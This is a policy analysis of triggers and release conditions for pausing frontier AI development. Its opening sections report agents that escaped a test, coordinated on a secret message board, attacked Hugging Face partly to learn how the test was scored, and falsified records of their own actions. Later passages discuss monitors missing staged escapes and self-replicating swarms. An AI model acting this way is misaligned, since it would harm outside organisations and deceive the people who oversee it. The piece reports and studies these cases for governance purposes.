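Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but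 thought it would help the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so in parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

The incident did not come close to a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under SB 53, that leaves only the fourth category, deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after the disclosure, found each part of the legal test uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knew yet whether the agents had tried to hide what they did, and Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish. They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. KQED describes the law as excluding this kind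 of evaluation, but the statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena.

On 10 August an official from California's emergency services office told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later. The falsified records strengthen the case for deception but don't settle it, because in the instances the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not OpenAI's staff. The state therefore ruled out a report before the facts needed to apply the definition were public. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law for this, because incident reports are supposed to produce that information.

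New York's first definition would very probably have covered the break-in, since the agents acted in ways nobody had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it too.

The EU result is less clear. The code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, but it gives precedence to the AI Act's definition, under which a breach must lead to one of the serious harms the Act lists. OpenAI filed an EU report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it promptly.

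### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. In the same war, Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The death toll at the school is more than twice SB 53's threshold, so the main obstacle to applying a harm trigger would be establishing whether AI caused the deaths.

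Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but AI's role is disputed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

To apply a trigger, someone would need to know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude contributed to the proposal, and whether officers using the same outdated intelligence would have chosen the school without either. The answers are in military records. It is also unclear whose development should stop, since Palantir built the system and Anthropic built a model inside it. The US government would be best placed to decide, but it would be judging its own military.

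Existing definitions would probably exclude the Minab strike even if investigators blamed the AI. If a human approved the strike, it would not count as a model acting without meaningful oversight, and SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

One way around a stalled investigation is to halt first and establish the cause afterwards, as food companies do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom KQED interviewed, compared the July hack to an outbreak of illness linked to a lettuce supplier, which withdrew its lettuce before anyone had confirmed the source. The EU's code similarly requires a report once a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. If the same standard applied to pauses, a halt could begin within days. But if the cause at Minab turned out to be an old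 map, the halt would have stopped the wrong activity while the military kept using the map.

### Reasons to wait for harm

People find it hard to argue with an event that has happened. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. After agents escaped a test and attacked a company in July 2026, nobody could reasonably call that risk hypothetical. Even so, two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

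False alarms should also be rare, because a realised-harm trigger halts development only after something has gone wrong, although people may blame the wrong model for it. In the earlier example with 20 models, by contrast, a third of the halts were mistakes. A realised-harm trigger also covers dangers that nobody thought to test for. A tester in June would probably not have checked whether hundreds of agents would organise through a secret message board and sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

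The biggest advantage of harm-based triggers is probably political will. The researcher behind the 2023 ladder predicted that conditions more obviously tied to harm would face less opposition, and public opinion often shifts after disasters. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after it became law, but a month after the break-in it asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

### What waiting can cost

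The first event to cross the threshold may cause harm that cannot be undone. Amodei argues that the July incident should count even though it did little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, damage could jump from almost nothing to $300 billion, 300 times the trigger's threshold, with no $1 billion incident to set it off first. Withdrawing the model would not remove the copies already running on other people's machines.

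Small harms are also a poor guide to large ones. Suppose AI causes 1,000 minor incidents a year at $1 million each, and each year also carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The disaster accounts for ten times as much expected damage as the minor incidents ($10 billion a year against $1 billion). But there is about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without a disaster, leaving only minor incidents on record. Reducing those incidents might not make a disaster less likely if the two have different causes.

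Pausing development after an incident also gives companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a two-week halt costs a developer $200 million, and a hidden incident has a one in four chance of being discovered. A developer that cared only about money would report the incident only if the penalty for hiding it were above $800 million. The first version of New York's RAISE Act capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even the current duty to report, which costs far less to obey, is hard to check. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

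European regulators have tried to make reporting less threatening. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice. Companies would be even harder to reassure if a report also stopped their training.

### Near misses as a compromise

A trigger based on near misses can fire before anyone is hurt, and a near miss still has some of the persuasive force of a real event. Precursors to the July incident could have set off such a trigger. OpenAI's agents first showed the behaviour behind the breach in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting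 security flaws and leaving their test environments. A rule that halted similar tests after the first escape might have prevented the attack.

Such a rule would work only if someone noticed the escape. OpenAI (2026) found that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, so better monitoring was available. The rule would also have to cover unreleased models, because developers often use their strongest models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus more on these models for that reason.

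Whether an incident could have caused serious harm is much harder to judge than whether it did. A developer can always argue that an escaped agent would have stopped in time, so a workable rule needs observable criteria. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope, and what it did to avoid detection. A trigger could require a high grade on both, for example when an agent breaks out of its test environment and then erases the evidence. With a lower threshold, each of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK tests might have caused a separate halt.

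The grades would depend on evidence that the developer holds. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, they would retrain a model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could take longer than a short pause, so the pause would probably have to start on the basis of a preliminary grade.

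Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This helps regulators learn how common near misses are, but to order a pause they need to know which company was involved. Arnold and Llerena also suggest broad definitions for light duties and narrower ones for heavier duties. A pause rule could likewise require confidential reports for most near misses and a halt only for the worst. Companies would have less reason to hide an event if the halt were short and covered only the kind of training or testing involved.

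Waiting for a second warning is risky too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could happen if later agents were better at falsifying their transcripts than these were, because people might then not detect a near miss.

### What changed after July 2026

The incident led to a pause, though no rule required one. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause in mid-August, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, test them against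 attacks and extend its monitoring, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

This was close to a harm-triggered pause, but OpenAI had set no threshold beforehand, and it decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. Other research and customer products continued. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes by their own models.

OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could" bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This near-miss definition would cover the Hugging Face incident but not attacks confined to a developer's own systems, though OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's systems. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, separately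 called for a national law with a pause mechanism, but The Next Web's account mentions no trigger for it.

Mission Local reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation into the hack. The prospect of an investigation may make other companies more careful, but it also gives them another reason not to disclose hacks.

Outside investigators still depend on the company's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. One company's pause also did not oblige any other to slow down. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider they still wanted the government to intervene, because only the leading companies are able to ease off.

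## What the pause stops and what ends it

Suppose the capability trigger for Heron has just fired. The regulator can order the developer to stop selling Heron, stop using it inside the company, stop large training runs, or stop all research that makes models more capable.

| What stops | What carries on | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Training, research and use inside the company | Which models customers can reach |
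| Use inside the company | Research with older models | Which model each research job uses |
| Large training runs | Small experiments, better algorithms, purchases of chips | The size of each run |
| All capability research | Sales of existing models, and safety research if the order allows it | What all of the company's compute is doing |

Pausing only the release prevents misuse by customers, but engineers can keep using Heron to build its successor. Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company could follow every prediction and still improve its algorithms until a foreign government stole them and deployed the resulting model. Companies would also have less reason to release strong models or try them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public would know less about what the models can do.

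Although a halt to all capability research is the broadest order, it is one of the simpler ones to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, so that any other use is a violation. A company could get around this by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the project would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Even then, people could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

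Allowing safety research during the halt makes enforcement harder, because much of it also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that presented capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors.

### How research piles up during a training halt

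If an order stops only large training runs, researchers can keep testing ideas in small experiments and the company can keep buying chips. The result is an overhang of unused research and compute.

Suppose such a halt lasts a year. In that time, the company's compute doubles every six months, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three, the low end of the range that Barnett cites. The first training run after the halt can then be 12 times as powerful as the last one before it (4 × 3). Without the halt, the company might have made the same progress in four quarterly steps of less than twofold each, with tests after every step. A safety margin designed for those steps could be far too small for a single 12-fold jump.

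According to a comment on the 2023 post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, progress may partly catch up with its old trend over time after a pause, so that powerful AI arrives later but the critical period just before it is shorter. That would be a bad trade if safety researchers learn most from the models of that period.

Stopping all capability research prevents a buildup of new algorithms, but chips can still accumulate. The AI Futures Project worries about this chip buildup mainly under international agreements, which could last for years or decades and leave a huge stock of compute available if they collapsed.

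### When a pause adds risk

Overhang does not always make a pause harmful. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between the full automation of software engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan's main assumptions, taken from the AI Futures Project, are that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

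In the model, running an AI system adds some danger every month, and each advance to a more capable system adds more. A pause stops the advances, but the existing system keeps running. The net benefit of a short pause, per month, is

v = mA − w

where

- A is the danger still ahead if development continues as planned
- m is the share of that danger that a month of safety research removes
- w is the danger of running the current system for a month.

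Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each moment. A total of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to H = 1.386. At the start of the period, m is 0.0861 and w is 0.00235, which gives

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and every month of pause adds w. If compute also stays fixed, a 12-month pause at the start would add 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. Waiting adds little risk at this stage because the system is still fairly safe. By the end of the 18 months, w is about 0.6, and one month of waiting carries a 45% chance of catastrophe.

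Growing compute can reverse this result. During a 12-month pause at the start, the company's compute quadruples. By Gan's equations, the remaining development then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the company spends less time running each of the later, more dangerous systems. This reduces the hazard by 0.201, about seven times the amount that waiting adds, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points to about 70%. If the pause starts later, the reduction hardly changes, but waiting adds more hazard. After month 12.8, starting a 12-month pause in which nothing is learned increases the risk.

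This benefit depends on an advance being equally dangerous however quickly the company makes it. If rushing makes advances more dangerous, for example because testers cannot keep up, a fast restart could make the pause harmful. Gan identifies this as the overhang worry. The same stock of chips can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much of the danger comes from haste and how much from the passage of time.

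A regulator can reduce the problem by limiting the speed of the restart. After a year's wait, a company can follow its original schedule using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if the research compute is moved to safety and development then resumes at its original pace. A similar pause that starts six weeks later and ends with an unrestricted restart leaves the risk at 20%.

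These percentages follow from judgements rather than data. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess of a fall from 75% to 40%. The formula is more useful than the numbers because it shows why an early pause used for research is worth more than a late one in which nobody learns much.

### Waiting periods

If Heron finished training on 30 June under a 60-day waiting period, the engineers could not use it to build its successor until the end of August. They would keep using Heron's predecessor until then.

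Amodei proposes this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies already use models for small parts of AI research, so he wants a principled line between that and full automation. A qualified agency could substantially extend the 60 to 90 days he proposes.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial version. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on the company's separate six-week delay in pretraining. He says the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. This resembles a conditional pause, since Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it then met. But in the quoted passage Amodei does not say how an outsider could tell when Anthropic had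 met that standard.

Lifland estimated the effect of all three measures with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
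| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

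All of these figures come from models. Lifland's are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The two sets of estimates share a modelling approach, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the approach is right.

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The modelled delay from postponing pretraining is even shorter, at 2–3 days, because other research continues, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A comment under StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the postponed run.

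In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of about nine months before a developer's own researchers can use a new model. It likes that a long wait would probably give the public access first. It also expects the rule to slow progress most if AI research is accelerating quickly, so people who doubt such acceleration will happen have little reason to object.

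A wait adds most of its time late in development, when models would otherwise be improving fastest. The AI Futures Project considers this time especially valuable because capable models can help with safety research. In Gan's model, though, this time is also the most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, a lag long enough to delay development by a year increases the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. The benefit of a long wait therefore depends on how well researchers use it.

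### Safety cases and risk ceilings

A time-limited pause ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. If the release condition is a safety case, the pause ends when the developer can show that going ahead is safe enough. Westover describes a version in which a company that fails to convince outside auditors must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

For example, Heron's developer might concede that Heron can copy itself but argue that monitoring software would catch any attempt. Suppose the auditors stage 50 escapes and the software misses ten. The developer then has to improve the software or find another safeguard, and resubmit the case. The auditors still have to decide how many misses are acceptable and whether staged escapes resemble the ones a more capable model would attempt.

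A risk ceiling limits the estimated risk from each company's operations. The AI Futures Project's ceiling is 1% existential risk per company per month. The government would choose several independent assessors and require frontier companies to give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. A weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, would determine whether the company was under the ceiling. A company above it would have to slow down, withdraw a model or add safeguards until the average fell below the ceiling.

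The project thought the United States could reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40% on its own while staying ahead of China, and it derived the 1% threshold from that estimate. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The project calls the threshold enormously high. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

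A monthly limit also does not limit the total risk. If the same three companies took 30 months, always at the limit, their combined risk would rise to about 60%. In practice, the early months should be much safer than the limit allows. Gan suggests a budget for cumulative risk instead.

Meeting a ceiling might take longer than anyone can wait. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% per company per month, and the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if the company devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole effort about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available if the company can accept a year's delay. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 34 months, and no rule can meet both the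 ceiling and the deadline.

### Westover's objections and the replies

Westover published the case against safety-case pacing on the AI Futures Project's blog, less than four months after the project called a risk-based regime its best guess at the ideal. The project had also warned that such a regime would need more preparation and might be hard to run well, so much of the disagreement is about what governments could do now.

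One objection is that the rule triggers a pause too late. Besides the dangers of theft and of stopping too slowly, Westover argues that rivals will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious. A pause that starts only when a safety case fails may also surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate with other countries. Westover thinks the July attack on Hugging Face and the companies' security failures are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

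Part of this objection applies only to rules about release. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would let the government block either. The AI Futures Project's ceiling also covers all of a company's operations. On timing, the project argued in August that a fixed limit on research compute, the main alternative, causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. A risk-based rule can delay development later, when a slowdown does more good.

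Gan's results partly support each side. Across ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about safety research, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety always reduced the probability of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, which favours fixed limits for a government that does not know which assumptions hold.

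Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because the developer has to supply the proof, it would stay paused if auditors applied the standard strictly. But Westover expects them to rely on confusing and contested judgements while companies press hard to continue, so that dangerous projects go ahead with the auditors' approval.

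The AI Futures Project made the same point about pressure in August and has no complete answer to it. Using several assessors should help, because a company would have to sway more than one. But it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a compute limit than that an assessor was biased. Westover also worries that auditors could show favouritism by judging similar cases differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

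Lifland, who gave Westover feedback on the post, agrees that contested judgements seem unavoidable with today's methods. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it supports safety cases only as an addition to other limits. Westover does not reject risk assessment, but wants governments to restrict research compute or the use of new models while people develop a proper science of it.

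Westover also warns that a pause under this rule may last too long, either letting an adversary build powerful AI first or delaying its benefits. This could happen if safety research is less productive than expected. In Gan's model, a ceiling that causes a one-year delay at the assumed productivity would cause a delay of 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. The AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up. That protects the American lead, but it would raise the limit just as the race became more dangerous.

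Others disagree about whether development would ever restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring a long slump in AI that would be hard to reverse. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that offers so much. She also thinks stopping too much matters far less than stopping too little. Investors could easily lose interest for several years, but that would be a much smaller loss than never building the technology.

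### Pauses that depend on rivals

A release condition can also depend on what other developers do. Irving proposes that a leading company announce a halt to its frontier training runs, and possibly to its small-scale capability research too. The company would define the halt to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. It would resume if the halt did not lead others to pause.

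Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him defining it as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Alexander wants a global pause but thinks one probably won't happen. In that case, he thinks the world is safer if companies that take alignment seriously stay at the frontier, which they can't do if they have simply stopped.

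Irving's version has a plan for what happens if the race continues, and Irving says that Alexander admits deep in the post to arguing against a weaker version. In a later reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Irving and Alexander therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about whether one company should stop before the others have agreed to.

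That depends partly on what would be lost if the attempt failed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose nearest rival is six months behind, and finds that the leader can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. That figure depends mostly on the paper's assumption about how quickly the rival could catch up. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. A single American company has less time, because by Amodei's account its domestic rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. It could probably try a pause of weeks or a few months without being overtaken.

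The condition is also hard to apply. Suppose Heron's developer stops in September and promises to resume in March unless two rivals have stopped too. By March, one rival has postponed a training run by six weeks, and another says it has slowed down but won't let anyone check. The developer could defend either resuming or staying stopped. This ambiguity is why Irving rejects Alexander's view that a conditional pause must be easier to obtain than an unconditional one. A clear test, such as an auditor's confirmation that a rival has started no run above a certain size, would remove some of the doubt, but it requires the rival's cooperation.

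Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Alexander's plan for what to do if agreement fails. Under that plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as early as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik considers this functionally the same as openly racing to dominate. Irving's pause could lead to much the same outcome if no rivals joined it, but only after the pausing company had given them a chance to stop.

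### A pledge among researchers

Researchers could make a similar conditional promise without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop working on more capable models for at least K months. The pledge would take effect only once at least N employees at every frontier company had signed. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The paper also suggests surveying employees to find out which version, if any, they would accept.

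A website would verify that each person works at a frontier company and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, so that nobody would have to take the risk alone. It would publish running totals for each company, without naming the companies, so that signatories could see when the pledge was close to taking effect. The author hopes that even a pledge that never took effect would impress governments more than another open letter, because the signatories would have offered to give something up.

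The condition is demanding because it depends on the company with the fewest signatories. The proposed list has seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 50, the pledge would not take effect even if six companies had 300 signatures each and the seventh had 49. Chinese researchers might face closer government scrutiny for joining, and the author wonders whether a version without them would be worthwhile.

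Signatories could lose their jobs, and foreigners on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author also knows of no risk-free way to verify employment without alerting an employer.

A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that companies still need their researchers but accepted that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

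## What experts and the public say about pause triggers

In 2023, a few months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 specialists, and 93% agreed that AI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The word "sufficiently" probably raised agreement, since each specialist could imagine a threshold that seemed reasonable.

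### What experts want thresholds to decide

A later survey was much more specific. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Academia, government, industry and civil society each supplied between 20% and 26% of the respondents, and almost a third of respondents lived in the United States.

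The survey distinguished two kinds of capability trigger. A "capability threshold" specified a dangerous ability and the safeguards that would be adequate for it, while a "red line" was an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable. A "risk threshold" was an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm would be. Respondents rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

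| Threshold | Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Companies should pause until their model no longer crosses it | 1.27 |
| Red line | It should determine whether development pauses | 0.93 |
| Capability | Companies should pause if they cannot provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Capability | It should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
| Capability | It should determine whether a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
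| Estimated risk | It should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Estimated risk | It should not be part of a strict rule, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
| Training compute | It should identify models that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Training compute | It should not show by itself that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |

Experts were more willing to support a pause when the condition was more severe. The general statement that capability thresholds should determine pauses was one of the most divisive in the survey, and 22% neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Support was higher for pausing when safeguards had failed, and higher still for red lines. Part of the difference may come from people dropping out, since about 138 answered the general statements and only about 116 answered the later ones on what companies should do.

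Compute thresholds divided the experts most. On average, the experts were close to neutral (0.28) on whether any threshold should use training compute. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute even to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it on average (0.79). Only about 25 respondents were from the private sector, so their average is imprecise. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, and three thought compute was enough on its own.

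These answers count against treating a FLOP total as proof of danger. We can't infer from them what the experts would think of a compute cap like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because none of the statements proposed stopping training at a compute limit.

The experts wanted companies to examine a model further if its estimated harm exceeded a risk threshold (1.49), but they were evenly balanced on whether the threshold should be binding. They agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under the threshold (1.44). Both problems would affect the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling. The survey did not cover triggers based on harm that had already happened.

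The experts were clearest about who should set thresholds. They favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They disagreed with leaving the task to governments alone (−0.42) and, much more strongly, with leaving it to companies alone (−1.43), as the companies' current frameworks do. They preferred accredited third parties to check whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.28), but moderately accepted checks by governments (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

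Schuett and colleagues warn that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so their questions may have made thresholds seem more desirable. The answers also predate the July 2026 break-in and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

### Public polls, sorted by the condition in the question

Most polls ask about the speed of AI development without specifying any conditions for a pause. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports one such poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. A CBS News poll from the same month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The clearest figures on an unconditional pause are from 2023, when YouGov asked about a six-month pause and the research group Rethink Priorities asked about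 "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems".

Other questions specify what would end the pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Its question opens with a statement that some experts have proposed this, and it lists no drawbacks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

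The most useful recent poll is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in online panels. It asked them to choose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It also asked whether they agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it.

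| Condition | Poll | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% | 35% said "about right" or "too slow" |
| None | YouGov, 2023 | Six-month pause | 58–61% | |
| None | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause on large-scale AI | 51% | |
| Until regulation is stronger | Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Temporary pause | 67% | 16% |
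| Until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, October 2025, US adults | Immediate pause | 64% | |
| Until proven safe | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| Until proven safe | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% | 66% |
| Until control is demonstrated | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Don't build smarter-than-human AI | 82% | 8% |
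| If dangerous abilities appear | No known poll | | | |
| After a disaster | No known poll | | | |

The two empty rows matter most for conditional pauses. A pause "until proven safe" starts immediately, so the condition in the question determines only when it ends. The polls therefore measure support for pauses that start unconditionally and end under different conditions. They provide little evidence about whether people would prefer to wait for a failed test or an accident before pausing.

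People seem to prefer a conditional halt to a permanent ban. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, as summarised by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 40% wanted to halt work on expert-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable, while 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. Another 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

Support for a pause also depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% of voters supported the temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when it was mandatory standards. The institute found a smaller effect for local data centres. There, 57% wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% did when the data centre came with guardrails.

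This result fits part of the prediction from the 2023 forum debate, that milder conditions would meet less opposition. But the standards option was also more clearly tied to harm, because it named bioweapons and loss of human control. The poll cannot show which difference led more people to support it.

### Why separate polls cannot rank the triggers

No published poll seems to compare pause triggers by giving randomly chosen respondents different wordings. The AI Policy Institute measured support for federal oversight under eight framings and found between 59% and 78% in favor, but no framing varied what would start a pause. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers in Stockholm and Gothenburg, uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. That method would suit pause triggers well, but the study is about AI in workplaces,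 policing and warfare.

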